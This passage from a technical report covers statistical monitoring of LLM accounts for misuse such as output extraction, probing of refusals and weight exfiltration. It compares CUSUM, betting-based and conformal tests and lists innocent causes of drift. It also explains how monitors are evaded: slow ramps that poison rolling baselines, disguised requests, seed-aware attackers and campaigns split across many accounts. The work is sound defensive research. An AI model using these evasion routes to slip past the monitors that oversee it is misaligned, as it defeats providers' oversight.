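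The most relevant evidence is Khilar's test of ramps on LLM requests. A simulated extraction campaign across 50 accounts grew steadily during the eight weeks before the test, contaminating both the reference data and the past scores used to set the thresholds. The weekly detection rate fell from 98% to 32% for the most robust detector, and from 80% to 2% and from 89% to 0% for the other two.

A longer history did not protect the detectors. They set the threshold at the 99th percentile of past scores, so once more than 1% of past windows contain the campaign, those windows determine the threshold. In a 100-week history, two contaminated weeks would be enough. The ramp reduced one detector's detection rate from 80% to 2%, but only from 79% to 32% when that detector set its threshold using just the previous eight weeks.

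Khilar's test used requests from groups of accounts and a population baseline. An attacker who controls one account's entire history might find this even easier, but no one seems to have measured how a slow ramp affects a monitor that tracks a single account's responses.

### Remedies and how well they work

The most obvious remedy is to keep a frozen baseline beside the rolling one. Khilar recommends this and tested part of it. On an earlier set of weeks, the detector with a rolling baseline caught 95% of campaigns that arrived suddenly and 12% of those that ramped up. Replacing the rolling baseline with one frozen from early weeks raised the detection rate for campaigns that ramped up to 44%, but the false-positive rate was 5.2%, against a target of 1%.

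Khilar also tried using the two references together. A campaign that ramps up should move away from the frozen reference faster than from the rolling one, so Khilar tested for a growing difference between the two scores. The test detected only 3% of ramps.

Khilar also recommends auditing changes in the thresholds. A threshold that rises week after week could mean that a campaign has been contaminating the scores used to set it, or that ordinary use has become more varied. Khilar did not test whether an audit can distinguish the two. The paper lists a defence against such poisoning as future work.

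Liu and colleagues suggested several precautions, including trusted seed data, controlled updates and regular recalibration, but did not test them. Trusted data is easier to find for a population than for one account. A provider could build a group baseline from customers it knows well, but it can't be sure that an unfamiliar user's first month was free of misuse.

They also suggest using robust statistics, which limit the influence of unusual data. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) took this approach in *Antidote*, a defence for the PCA detector. In Nelson's comparison, Antidote performed about as well as the original detector on clean traffic. When an attacker added 10% junk traffic during one training week, the original became much worse and Antidote only slightly worse.

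A simple robust baseline for an LLM account would be the median of the daily shares instead of the mean. Three days of misuse in a month would barely move it. But the median does not protect against a steady ramp. Once the ramp in the earlier example has lasted 27 days, the median of the previous 27 days is the same as the mean, and the gap is still 7 points.

A provider could instead limit how far an account's responses may drift before it reviews them. It would keep a frozen baseline for each account and replace it only after a person or another model had read a sample of the recent responses. With a limit of 15 points, the ramp of 0.5 points a day would trigger a review after 30 days, and a slower ramp would only postpone it. The provider would also have to review every honest user whose work had changed by that much, and a reviewer who mistook the misuse for ordinary work would make it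 part of the new baseline.

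## Detecting slow change without constant false alarms

Even with a clean baseline, a provider that tests every account every week will eventually flag almost every innocent one. If the weekly test has a 1% false-positive rate and the weeks are independent, an innocent account has a 59% chance (0.99<sup>52</sup>) of getting through a year without an alarm. The test therefore flags about 41% of innocent accounts within a year and 93% within five years. With a million innocent accounts, it raises about 10,000 false alarms every week.

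Testing more often produces more false alarms. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) studied a common way of monitoring an LLM judge, a model that scores other models' outputs. The method compares the judge's recent scores with human scores and repeats the test at the 5% significance level after every new observation. When nothing had changed, it raised an alarm in 75% of runs on one dataset and 67% on another.

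A provider could compensate with a stricter threshold, such as 0.02% a week, which keeps the yearly chance of a false alarm near 1%. But a weekly test ignores all earlier weeks, so it is bad at finding small, lasting changes. If an account receives 35 responses a week and its refusal rate rises from 2% to 5%, a test that requires four refusals in a week would flag it in only about 10% of weeks. Ten weeks in a row with two refusals each would be strong evidence of a change, even though one such week means little.

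### The cumulative sum test

The cumulative sum (CUSUM) test, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, carries evidence over from one response to the next. To detect a rise in refusals from 2% to 5%, it works as follows:

1. The total starts at zero.
2. Each refusal adds ln(0.05/0.02), or 0.916, because a refusal is 2.5 times as likely at the new rate. Every other response adds ln(0.95/0.98), or −0.031.
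3. If the total falls below zero, the test resets it to zero.
4. The test raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold $b$.

In symbols, if $f_0$ and $f_1$ are the probabilities of a response $X_n$ before and after the change, the total is

$$W_n=\max\left\{0,\;W_{n-1}+\ln\frac{f_1(X_n)}{f_0(X_n)}\right\},\qquad W_0=0$$

If the total is zero and the model refuses a request, the total rises to 0.916. Ten ordinary responses lower it to 0.605, and a second refusal raises it to 1.522. If the next 49 responses are ordinary, the total returns to zero.

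Without the reset, a long history of innocent use would hide a later change. At a 2% refusal rate, the total falls by 0.0121 per response on average, so after a year at 50 responses a day it would be about −222. If refusals then rose to 5%, the total would take about 13,600 responses, or nine months, to return to zero.

At a 5% refusal rate, each response adds 0.0163 on average, which is the KL divergence between the two rates. Dividing the threshold by this number gives the approximate delay.

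| Threshold | Responses needed | At 50 a day | At 5 a day | Guaranteed average wait for a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ln 1,000 = 6.9 | 424 | 8.5 days | 85 days | 1,000 responses |
| ln 1,000,000 = 13.8 | 849 | 17 days | 170 days | 1,000,000 responses |

The average wait for a false alarm is the test's average run length. The guarantee used here, from *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026), is that the average run length is at least $e^b$. Doubling the delay therefore makes the guaranteed wait a thousand times longer. The guarantee is also cautious, since a direct calculation for this account with the lower threshold gives an average wait of more than 80,000 responses, or about four and a half years at 50 a day.

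When the two rates are known, there is little room to improve the test. Halme and Koivunen explain that, for long run lengths, no test can have a worst-case average delay much shorter than the logarithm of the run length divided by the KL divergence. To speed up detection for a quiet account, a provider therefore needs more responses, or a property of the responses that changes more, rather than a better formula.

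### Gradual changes and changes of unknown size

Smaller changes take far longer to detect. If refusals rise from 2% to only 3%, each response adds an average of 0.0022 to the evidence, even when the test is tuned to the 3% rate. Reaching the threshold of ln 1,000 takes about 3,100 responses, which is two months at 50 responses a day and more than a year and a half at 5.

A provider rarely knows the new rate in advance, and guessing too high does more harm than guessing too low. The test tuned to 5% is nearly useless against a rise to 3%, because any rate below about 3.3% fits 2% better than 5%, so the test's total still tends to fall. If refusals jump to 10%, the same test needs about 109 responses, compared with 82 for a test tuned to 10%.

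One solution is to run several tests at once, tuned for example to rates of 3%, 5%, 10% and 30%. To keep the same guarantee, each of the four thresholds has to increase by ln 4, or 1.39, which delays detection of a rise to 5% by about 85 responses. Halme and Koivunen also describe a version that keeps re-estimating the new rate from the most recent responses.

Gradual changes take longer to detect because they start small. Suppose refusals rise steadily from 2% to 5% over 60 days in an account that receives 50 responses a day. The total stays near zero until about day 26, when the refusal rate passes 3.3%. The total reaches the alarm threshold of ln 1,000 on about day 50, when the rate is 4.5%. This assumes a frozen baseline; a rolling one would delay the alarm further.

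### Testing by betting

CUSUM limits how often false alarms happen, but it will eventually raise one on every account that stays active. Another family of tests can limit the chance that an innocent account *ever* sets off an alarm, even if the provider checks after every response.

Imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets on refusals, at odds that are fair if the true refusal rate is 2%. One fair bet multiplies the gambler's money by 2.5 after a refusal and by 0.969 after any other response. The average multiplier is 0.02 × 2.5 + 0.98 × 0.969, which is about 1. As long as the rate stays at 2%, the gambler can't expect to make a profit, so a large fortune is evidence that the rate has risen.

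The table shows how the money grows or shrinks if refusals arrive at exactly their average rate.

| Responses | Money at 2% refusals | Money at 5% refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $0.30 | $5.09 |
| 200 | $0.09 | $25.94 |
| 300 | $0.03 | $132 |

If the provider raises an alarm at $100, an innocent account has at most a 1% chance of ever setting it off. In general, if $M_n$ is the money after $n$ responses, then

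$$P\left(\sup_n M_n\ge \frac1\alpha\right)\le\alpha$$

This is Ville's inequality. It holds because if the gambler reached $100 more than 1% of the time, quitting at that point would turn $1 into more than $1 on average, which fair bets cannot do. An e-process is any running measure of evidence whose expected value on innocent data is at most 1, whenever the provider chooses to stop.

These bets use the same evidence as CUSUM, since ln 2.5 is 0.916, but CUSUM in effect tops the gambler's money up to $1 whenever it falls below that. The top-ups make a false alarm inevitable in the long run, but without them the gambler may be almost broke by the time an account changes. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, 2026) shows that the delay of a test without top-ups can grow in proportion to the length of the innocent history.

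Their remedy is to start a new gambler at every response and divide the original dollar among all of them. The lifetime limit on false alarms still holds, and a gambler who starts near the change has no old losses to recover. In their simulations, this method detected late changes up to about 350 times faster than the original test. But later gamblers start with less money, which adds at least 600 responses to the delay in the refusal example if the account changes after a year at 50 responses a day.

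If every new gambler instead gets a full dollar, the provider loses the lifetime limit but keeps a guaranteed average run length, as with CUSUM. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) develops this approach for cases where the exact distributions before and after the change are unknown.

### Conformal test martingales

The bets so far need a baseline rate. A conformal test martingale replaces it with a ranking:

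1. The provider gives each new response a score, such as its length.
2. It ranks the response among all those the account has received so far. If a response is the longest of 100, its p-value is about 0.01.
3. It bets that p-values will be small. One fair bet multiplies the money by $1/(2\sqrt p)$, which is 5 for a p-value of 0.01, 1 for 0.25 and 0.5 for 1.

If the order of the responses carries no information, every p-value is equally likely (with ties broken at random), so the bets are fair regardless of the account's usual mix of responses. *Retrain or not retrain* (2021) uses these bets to build a test with a lifetime limit and a CUSUM version. According to *Validity and efficiency of the conformal CUSUM procedure* (2024), averaging several such martingales gives another valid one, which helps when the provider doesn't know what change to expect.

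One weakness of this method for monitoring misuse is that responses produced after a change are added to the ranking and gradually stop looking unusual. If an account has only 200 benign responses before someone starts using it for extraction, the test has to detect the change before the new responses outnumber the old ones many times over.

### Evidence from four studies

Li also compared betting with a calibrated relative of CUSUM, the Page–Hinkley test, on the same data. Both had to detect a subtle change after the judge switched to a different version of the model. The e-process detected it in 97% of runs on one dataset and 83% on the other, with false alarms in 3% of unchanged runs. Page–Hinkley also kept false alarms below the 10% target, but detected the change in only 8% and 40% of runs. CUSUM's optimality depends on knowing both distributions, so these results don't contradict it.

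*An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) uses betting to check whether a model has changed. The test sends the same prompts to an old and a new version and scores each response, for example for toxicity. A small neural network trained on earlier scores chooses the next bet. To ignore unimportant differences, the test divides the bettor's money by $e^{\varepsilon}$ at each step, where $\varepsilon$ is a tolerance set by whoever runs the test.

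With no tolerance and up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected almost 80% of the Llama 3 versions that had changed least after the researchers removed their safety training. Its false-positive rate stayed below 5%. In a translation experiment, the researchers set the tolerance to the difference that adding a few examples to the prompt would make. The test still distinguished Llama 3 from a better translation model in nearly every run after about 100 prompts.

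A provider could use this test to check its own updates, but not directly on an account, because a user won't send the same requests in March and June. The tolerance would still be useful for accounts, although it would slow detection. If the provider treats any refusal rate up to 3% as harmless, a rise to 5% provides 0.0057 nats of evidence per response instead of 0.0163, so reaching ln 1,000 takes about 1,200 responses instead of 424.

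Uncertainty about the baseline can have the same drawback. If an account had 30 refusals in 1,500 responses (2%), the provider can be 99% confident only that its true rate is below about 3%. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) uses an upper limit of this kind so that an estimate that is too low by chance doesn't make innocent responses look suspicious.

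The test looks for a hacked server that leaks a model's weights, the numbers that define it, by hiding them in its choice of words. A trusted server replays each prompt and checks whether it would have produced the same text. Harmless numerical differences also cause mismatches, so the test's bets are on how often a response contains a mismatch that such differences are unlikely to explain.

The researchers resampled 1,000 streams of 250 responses for each of four models. No innocent stream crossed the e-process threshold of 200. A fixed alarm, which went off at the first token that an existing rule classed as dangerous, flagged 98% to 100% of the innocent streams. The e-process caught every attack made without access to the server's random seed, after a median of 6 to 14 responses. Attackers who knew the seed could often evade it, and on one model it caught none of these attackers.

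Those results are weak evidence about slow change in real accounts. Each set of streams reused the same 250 responses in random order, which removed any drift and any dependence between neighbouring responses.

Khilar used real chat requests to measure how much a lifetime limit on false alarms delays a detector that looks for coordinated groups of accounts. A plain weekly alarm with a 1% threshold caught an undisguised extraction campaign in week 1, while a conformal test martingale with a 1% lifetime limit caught it in week 3. A small model trained on the answers the attacker collected had gained 8.8 percentage points on a school mathematics test by week 1 and 12.7 by week 3.

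But the plain alarm also went off within 16 weeks in a quarter of runs with no campaign. This is about what one would expect from the detector's actual weekly false-positive rate of 1.8%, since 1 − 0.982<sup>16</sup> is 25%.

The slower test took three weeks partly because Khilar had only about 320 past windows for ranking each new one. With so few, even the most extreme week could add only 2.24 to the natural logarithm of the gambler's money. The alarm required ln 100, or about 4.6, so two weeks were not quite enough. A longer clean history would raise the weekly limit.

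Disguise made the difference larger. When half of each account's requests were ordinary, the plain alarm went off in week 3 and the lifetime-limited one in week 15. In a later set of weeks, neither went off within 16 weeks. Khilar didn't run the lifetime-limited test on the detector that worked best against disguise.

### When one response affects the next

The CUSUM calculations assume that each response is independent of the last. But refusals cluster, and eight in a row are enough to pass the ln 1,000 threshold, even if the user is just persisting with an innocent question.

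Suppose an innocent account still has a 2% refusal rate overall, but its refusals always come in runs of four. With the ln 1,000 threshold, the average wait for a false alarm falls from more than 80,000 responses to about 1,500. With the ln 1,000,000 threshold, the average wait is about 14,000 responses, although the formula gives a minimum of one million. At 50 responses a day, that is about nine months instead of at least 55 years.

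Betting doesn't automatically solve this problem. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) proves a limit on false alarms for yes-or-no events without assuming independence, but the proof requires that the chance of an event, given everything that has happened so far, never exceeds the baseline. An account whose refusals come in runs of four breaks this condition, because three out of four refusals are immediately followed by another. If the bet after each of those refusals still uses odds based on a 2% chance, the winnings will grow quickly and can trigger a false alarm.

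The bets are fair again if the odds account for recent responses. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) suggests testing for a change in the conditional distribution of each observation given the earlier ones. For example, a provider could estimate one baseline refusal rate for responses that follow an ordinary response and another for those that follow a refusal.

A simpler option is to count a run of refusals as one event, or to record only whether each conversation contained a refusal. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues similarly record one result per response instead of one per token, so that dependence between tokens doesn't matter. Grouping refusals this way gives the provider fewer observations and loses some evidence of probing, which also produces runs of refusals. Conversations can depend on each other too, for example when a user spends a week on one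 sensitive project.

### Monitoring millions of accounts

A 1% lifetime limit still allows up to 10,000 false alarms among a million innocent accounts. To expect no more than ten, the provider has to lower each account's limit to one in 100,000, which means triggering the alarm at $100,000 instead of $100. In the refusal example, this increases the delay from about 283 responses to 707. Limiting the chance of even one false alarm among all the accounts to 1% would increase it to about 1,130 responses, which takes 23 days at 50 responses a day and more than seven months at five a day.

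CUSUM keeps raising false alarms for as long as it runs. If a million innocent accounts each receive 50 independent responses a day, the ln 1,000,000 threshold guarantees only that false alarms will average no more than 50 a day.

The provider may instead want to limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of its alarms that are false. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, show that no test with a finite average run length can do this in every situation. If no account has changed and the provider waits for the first alarm, that alarm will be false, however long it takes to arrive.

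One proposal is to limit the error relative to the expected monitoring time. For example, a limit of 0.0001 per day keeps the false discovery rate at or below 5% for any monitoring plan that lasts 500 days on average. If the provider uses e-processes and gives up a finite run length, it can limit the false discovery rate directly.

Their method also lowers the threshold when many accounts show strong evidence at once. With a million accounts and a 10% limit, a single suspicious account needs $10 million to be flagged, but if 1,000 accounts have at least $10,000 each, the provider can flag them all. In the refusal example, this reduces the delay from about 990 responses to 566. The accounts don't have to be independent, but each account's bets must stay fair given what has happened in all the others.

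In all these calculations, a false alarm is an alarm on an account that has not changed. If a user gets more refusals because they have started a legitimate job in computer security, an alarm still counts as a correct detection.

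## Telling misuse from ordinary changes in use

An account's responses can drift for innocent reasons. People change jobs, sit exams and hand work over to software agents, and providers update their models. Many of these events leave evidence that helps a provider rule out misuse, but some legitimate work produces the same responses as extraction or probing.

### Innocent causes and their marks

The table lists what one would expect to see. Nobody seems to have tested these marks on accounts whose history is known.

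| Cause | Likely change in the responses | Clue to the cause |
|---|---|---|
| New job or project | New subjects that appear within days and last for months | The user's language, hours and way of writing requests stay the same |
| Term dates and deadlines | A temporary rise in one subject | Many other accounts change on the same dates |
| Growing skill | Harder tasks and fewer failed attempts | The change takes months |
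| Switch from chat to agents or scripts | Far more responses, often code, at all hours | The subjects stay the same |
| Shared or transferred account | New subjects, languages and hours, all at once | The owner confirms it |
| New model version | Different lengths and formats | The change starts when the account begins using the new version |
| New refusal policy | More or fewer refusals in certain subjects | The change starts on a date the provider knows |

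Calendar effects are the easiest ordinary changes to recognise. In its June Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) found that personal use made up about 35% of Claude conversations on weekdays and just under half at weekends. Conversations about tax were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US tax deadline, as on an average day in May. Comparing whole weeks prevents a monitor from flagging ordinary weekend use as drift, but identifying a change caused by a tax deadline requires data from other accounts or the previous year.

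Even a large seasonal change can have more than one cause. Coursework fell from 19% of conversations on Claude's consumer service in November 2025 to 12% in February, according to the March edition of the same series (Anthropic, 2026). Some students were on winter break, but many casual users also joined around that time.

A switch to agents can greatly increase the number and length of responses. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) studied the use of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work. Between November 2025 and June 2026, monthly output tokens across Codex and ChatGPT rose 13-fold for the median OpenAI employee in a legal role and more than 50-fold for the median researcher. These are extreme cases, because OpenAI's staff know the tools unusually well and have no usage limits. But more than 10% of all Codex users ran three or more agents at once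 at some point each week, and a monitor could mistake their simultaneous requests for several people sharing a key.

Use can also grow a great deal without agents. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) followed firms that had adopted ChatGPT Enterprise by June 2025. The firms' combined output rose nearly fourfold by March 2026, and ordinary chat produced the overwhelming majority of it.

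Agents also change the kind of response a user gets, even if the user's work stays the same. Anthropic's March report explains that its coding agent, Claude Code, splits a job into smaller API calls, which Anthropic's classifier then labels as separate tasks. In the June report, the median chat that produced a blog post took 13 rounds of messages, while the median Claude Code session that produced one took a single human prompt. A provider could avoid some false alarms by recording the finished product of each session as well as the individual responses.

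Growing skill is harder to recognise. Anthropic's March report compares people who had signed up at least six months earlier with newer users. Claude judged the experienced group's conversations successful about five percentage points more often, and three points more often within the same narrow kinds of task. But the comparison covers different people at a single time, and those who got poor results may have left, so it cannot show how much any individual improved.

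*Your Users Drift While Your Model Stands Still* (tianpan.co) suggests, without much evidence, that ordinary users may also learn which wordings a model refuses and avoid them. The model would then refuse these users less often and answer questions it had refused before, as it does when a user probes it successfully.

Transferring an account is the innocent change that looks most like key theft. If a firm hires a contractor in another country and hands over its key, the subjects, language and hours of use may all change at once. The responses alone cannot show whether the owner agreed to the change.

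### How much individual users change

To set a sensible threshold for drift, a provider needs to know how much innocent accounts normally vary. Most published evidence is averaged over many users, and it is mixed.

Hicke and Tomlinson divided each Bing Copilot user's active days into quarters and compared the last quarter with the first. In the last quarter, users pursued about 10% to 30% fewer kinds of task and subject, and their messages were 6% to 10% more complex. Differences between light and heavy users were about ten times as large as these changes. Heavy users had also behaved differently from the start, which suggests that an account's own past is a better baseline than the average user's behavior. In WildChat, however, all but the most active users tried more kinds of task over time.

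ChatGPT's users seem to have changed more. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) classified a sample of about 1.1 million messages from consumer accounts. Messages unrelated to work rose from 53% of the total in June 2024 to 73% a year later. New users explained little of this rise, because the share also rose within each group of people who had signed up at the same time.

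This doesn't necessarily contradict the Copilot study. A group's mix of uses can change even if each member's mix stays the same, for example if people who use ChatGPT for personal matters start sending more messages, or if people who use it for work move to a company account. The two studies also covered different products and sorted messages differently.

Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, looked more closely at individual users. They separated the task from the wording around it in the opening messages of 139,535 WildChat conversations by 7,955 users. For example, "write a Python program" is a task, and "please" and "can you" count as wording.

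Among the 2,032 long-term users, the number of different tasks kept growing at a steady rate:

$$N_{\text{tasks}}\approx 0.645\,i+0.898$$

where $i$ is the number of conversations so far. The average user had therefore tried about 14 kinds of task after 20 conversations, and nearly two conversations in three brought a new one. Wording settled much faster. Users typically arrived at two to four ways of phrasing their requests within about five conversations. On a scale where 0 means identical, the wording of a user's successive requests differed by 0.08 to 0.11 on average, compared with 0.156 between different users.

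This is discouraging for monitoring based only on responses, which depend mostly on the user's changing tasks. The way a user words requests is steadier, so a provider that keeps both requests and responses could use wording to help distinguish a new project from a new user. If an account starts receiving unfamiliar kinds of response but its requests are worded as before, a new project is more likely. Zhu and colleagues did not test this use, and it would not work for software that sends every request in a fixed template.

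Less is known about accounts that use an API. *ServeGen* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) analysed billions of requests to Alibaba's cloud service and found that most clients behaved predictably, while a few large ones caused most of the shifts in traffic. But its analysis of individual clients covered only 48 hours, which is too short to reveal a new project or a change of job.

A public dataset could help fill the gap. Nixon, Durbin and colleagues (2026) released a year of records with *A Year in LLM Serving*, covering 6.12 billion requests by 314,970 users of a service that runs many companies' models. Across the service, inputs grew longer and responses shorter during the year. The records include an anonymous user ID and the length of every response, so researchers could use them to measure how much response lengths vary within accounts. They don't include the text, so researchers can't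 use them to measure subjects or refusals.

No published study appears to have measured how much the mix of code, prose and refusals in an ordinary account changes from month to month, so any fixed threshold for drift is partly a guess. Anthropic's June report classifies Claude's outputs, with explanations the most common at 17% of conversations, but it only gives totals for all users.

### Removing the effect of model updates

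A provider can estimate the effect of its own updates by comparing an account's change with that of similar accounts over the same dates:

$$\text{excess change}=(A_1-A_0)-(P_1-P_0)$$

Here $A_0$ and $A_1$ are the shares of the account's responses that are of one kind before and after the update, and $P_0$ and $P_1$ are the average shares for its peers. The calculation assumes that the account's share would otherwise have changed by as much as its peers' average did.

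This comparison also removes the typical user's reaction to an update. When OpenAI gave ChatGPT new image-generation abilities in spring 2025, the share of messages about images and other media spiked, then settled at a higher level than before. A user who started making pictures that April had drifted along with many others. Zhu and colleagues found that people who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 began to experiment with their wording again.

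The provider should also split the account's responses by model version. If responses have changed on a version that the provider has not changed, an update to another version cannot be the direct cause. However, people choose versions to suit their work. According to Anthropic's March report, users chose Opus, the company's most capable class of model at the time, for 34% of software developers' tasks and only 12% of tutors' tasks. If a user moves coding to a new version and leaves everything else on the old one, the mix of responses from the old version will change even though the user's work as a whole has not.

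A version's behaviour can also change while its name stays the same. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues mention that OpenAI occasionally updates ChatGPT's weights and its system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every request. The split is reliable only if the provider logs each of these changes and any change to separate safety filters.

The most direct check is to run the same prompts on the old and new versions of the model, as Richter and colleagues did. A general set of test prompts measures the update's average effect, but the effect on a particular account may be quite different if the user works in a subject where the new version is stricter. Rerunning a sample of the account's own earlier requests measures that effect.

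The provider can rerun old requests only if it has kept them, which its agreement with the customer may not allow, and if it still has the old model version or at least that version's recorded responses. Long conversations are harder to rerun because the user's later messages were reactions to the old model's answers. The provider can avoid this problem by keeping the recorded conversation up to a given point and asking the new version only for the next response.

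### A rise in refusals from 2% to 6%

Suppose an account received 1,500 responses in both May and June, and refusals rose from 30 (2%) to 90 (6%). The provider released a stricter model on 1 June, and refusals among similar accounts rose from 2% to 5% over the same two months.

The account's refusal rate rose by four points and its peers' by three, so the excess is one point, or 15 refusals. This is weak evidence of a change in the user. If responses are independent, the standard error of the excess is about 0.7 points. An innocent account whose true rate matched its peers' would show an excess of one point or more about 7% of the time, which would be about 70,000 accounts in a million. The account would need about 6,000 responses a month for a one-point excess to equal three standard errors.

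In practice the evidence is even weaker, because refusals cluster and peers react differently to an update. The provider should look at the spread of changes among the account's peers as well as the average. If one peer in ten rose by four points or more, this account's change is not unusual.

Rerunning May's requests on the new model can narrow down the cause of the rise in refusals. Suppose 10% of the account's requests in May were sensitive and the old model refused a fifth of them, for an overall refusal rate of 2%. The table shows three ways that rate could reach 6% in June.

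| Explanation | Sensitive requests in June | Share of these refused | Refusals in June | Refusals when the new model answers May's requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The update affects this user's subjects more than most | 10% | 60% | 6% | 6% |
| The user has more sensitive work | 12% | 50% | 6% | 5% |
| The user sent 16 probing requests, all refused | 11% | 55% | 6% | 5% |

If the new model refuses 6% of May's requests, the update is enough to explain the whole rise. If it refuses 5%, the user's requests have probably changed. But the test cannot distinguish 30 extra sensitive requests made during ordinary work from 16 attempts to get past the safeguards. To tell them apart, the provider would have to look at the requests themselves and at whether they arrived in one afternoon or over the whole month.

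The stricter model also makes the user's change look larger than it would have in May. The old model would have refused only six of the 30 extra sensitive requests, adding 0.4 points to the refusal rate instead of 1. After an update, a change in the user's behavior can therefore trigger an alarm that it would not have triggered before.

### Legitimate work that looks like misuse

Even with a perfect correction for model updates, some accounts will change for legitimate reasons in the way a monitor is designed to detect. For example, a company choosing between models may send each one thousands of test questions. Its account will suddenly receive many worked answers in one subject and one format, as would an account used for extraction.

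Khilar tested this with requests from groups of accounts. Innocent groups of three or ten accounts worked through GSM8K, a public test of school mathematics. They set off the detector in 79% to 80% of weeks, as often as distillation did. Khilar then repeated the test on later weeks that were not used to design the detector. The innocent groups set it off in 87% to 88% of those weeks, and distillation in 86%.

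A second detector, which looked for accounts whose requests had shifted in the same direction, flagged the ten-account test every week and the three-account test in 34% of weeks. It also flagged the distillation campaigns every week, but those used 50 accounts, so the difference may reflect the size of the group more than its purpose. Khilar concludes that the monitor detects a coordinated change of topic, not extraction. These results concern requests from groups of accounts, but monitoring one account's responses would pose the same problem.

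A better statistic cannot solve it if the two activities produce the same data. Suppose a share $\pi$ of innocent accounts receive responses with exactly the same distribution as extraction accounts. Any rule that flags a fraction $D$ of the extraction accounts must then flag the same fraction of these innocent ones, so the false-positive rate $\alpha$ is at least $\pi D$, and

$$D\le\frac{\alpha}{\pi}$$

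Khilar proves a limit on detection for groups of accounts, and the same argument applies to single accounts. For example, if 1% of innocent accounts run evaluations that look exactly like extraction, a provider that tolerates a false-positive rate of 0.1% can detect at most 10% of extraction accounts.

Safety research creates the same difficulty for detecting probing. A researcher who wants to know whether a model will explain how to make a poison has to ask it in many different ways. The researcher's account may receive the same burst of refusals, followed by the same forbidden answers, as a successful attacker's.

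Bulk labelling can look like extraction of short outputs. A shop that has a model mark 100,000 customer reviews as positive or negative receives 100,000 one-word responses. An AI company that uses another firm's model to grade training data may receive similar responses. Hicke and Tomlinson found huge spikes in the later WildChat data from requests that used identical templates for jobs such as translation and picking out names in a text. The templates do not show whether the results went into a business database or a training set.

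Some legitimate services also resemble relays. Nixon and colleagues suggest that the heavy users who call many models may be automated applications, proxy services or model routers. A router openly passes each customer's request to a suitable model, so its account receives responses as varied as a relay's.

Even a full record of requests and responses would not show whether distillation is authorised. A customer with permission to train a smaller model on the outputs can send the same prompts and receive the same answers as a customer without permission.

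### Evidence that could tell them apart

To separate these cases, a provider has to look beyond the size of the change.

| Evidence | How it helps | Main weakness | Can the provider see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared purpose | Gives the provider a plan to compare with actual use | The user can lie | Yes, if it asks |
| Contract | Shows whether the customer may distil the model or test its safeguards | Does not show what the customer actually does | Yes, for direct customers |
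| Persistence | An evaluation usually ends, while extraction often continues | A short campaign can still be useful | Yes, unless the user changes accounts |
| Breadth | An evaluation often uses a fixed set of known questions | Extraction can use the same questions | Yes |
| What the user does with the outputs | Separates training a model from grading or research | Usually happens on the user's own computers | Rarely |

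A declared purpose is most useful if it is specific and given before the work starts. Suppose an evaluator tells the provider that three accounts will run a test of 1,300 questions over two days. The provider can check that the test took place and stopped. If the accounts then receive 40,000 answers to other questions, their use no longer matches the declaration. An explanation given only after an alert deserves less trust, because a dishonest user could fit it to the activity the provider noticed.

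Contracts are harder to fake, but they may not cover everyone who uses an account or everything they do with it. A reseller can have a valid contract while one of its customers breaks the provider's rules. A research agreement may permit attempts to get past the safeguards but not training a competing model on the results.

Persistence is weaker evidence of misuse than it seems. Khilar trained small models on answers to mathematics questions and tested them on GSM8K. One gained 9.8 percentage points from 100 questions and nothing more from 900, probably because it already had the skill and only needed to learn the answer format. Another, which lacked the skill, gained 7.5 points from 1,000 questions and 15.9 from 10,000. A single run through a public test may therefore supply enough answers to be worth stealing. Honest evaluators come back whenever a new model appears, so their use can continue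 for years.

The breadth of a user's questions is also an ambiguous signal. Evaluators tend to ask every new model the same questions so that they can compare the scores, whereas someone collecting training data usually gains more from new questions. But a collector may want several answers to each question, and an evaluator may write new questions so that models cannot have seen them.

A provider could often tell misuse from ordinary use if it knew what the user did with the outputs, but it rarely does. Occasionally a later request reveals this, as when Zhipu allegedly used Claude to clean up transcripts it had already collected. Usually the provider has only the responses, which are identical whether a company grades and deletes them or trains a rival model on them. The provider can use drift to detect that an account's use has changed, but not to determine what the user intends. A company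 could run an honest evaluation, keep the answers and decide a year later to train a model on them, without any further change in the responses its account receives.

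## Extraction spread over many accounts

A monitor that follows one account at a time can detect misuse only if the misuse noticeably changes what that account receives. An attacker can avoid such a change by dividing a campaign among many accounts, each with an ordinary amount of traffic. To detect the campaign, a provider has to find which accounts belong to it. Most of the public evidence on how to do this comes from two studies by Khilar, an independent researcher. Both compare accounts with one another, using their requests or their timing, without measuring drift in any account's responses.

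### Why dividing the work hides it

Suppose that each month an attacker wants 1,500 worked maths solutions and can use accounts that each receive 1,500 ordinary responses, 5% of them about maths. The last column of the table shows the rise in each account's maths share divided by the variation typical of chance alone.

| Accounts used | Extra solutions per account | Maths share | Rise relative to chance variation |
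|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,500 | 52.5% | 119 |
| 50 | 30 | 6.9% | 3.3 |
| 500 | 3 | 5.2% | 0.3 |

When extraction is spread over 50 accounts, the change in each account is still detectable in principle, but chance would produce one as large in more than 400 of every million innocent accounts, and ordinary changes in use would add many more. With 500 accounts, the change in any one account is practically undetectable.

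The extraction would still be detectable if the provider knew which 500 accounts to combine, because the rise in their total maths share would be about 7.5 times the chance variation. But if the provider picks the 500 accounts whose maths share has risen most, it will probably find students preparing for an exam.

### The most distinctive group of ordinary users

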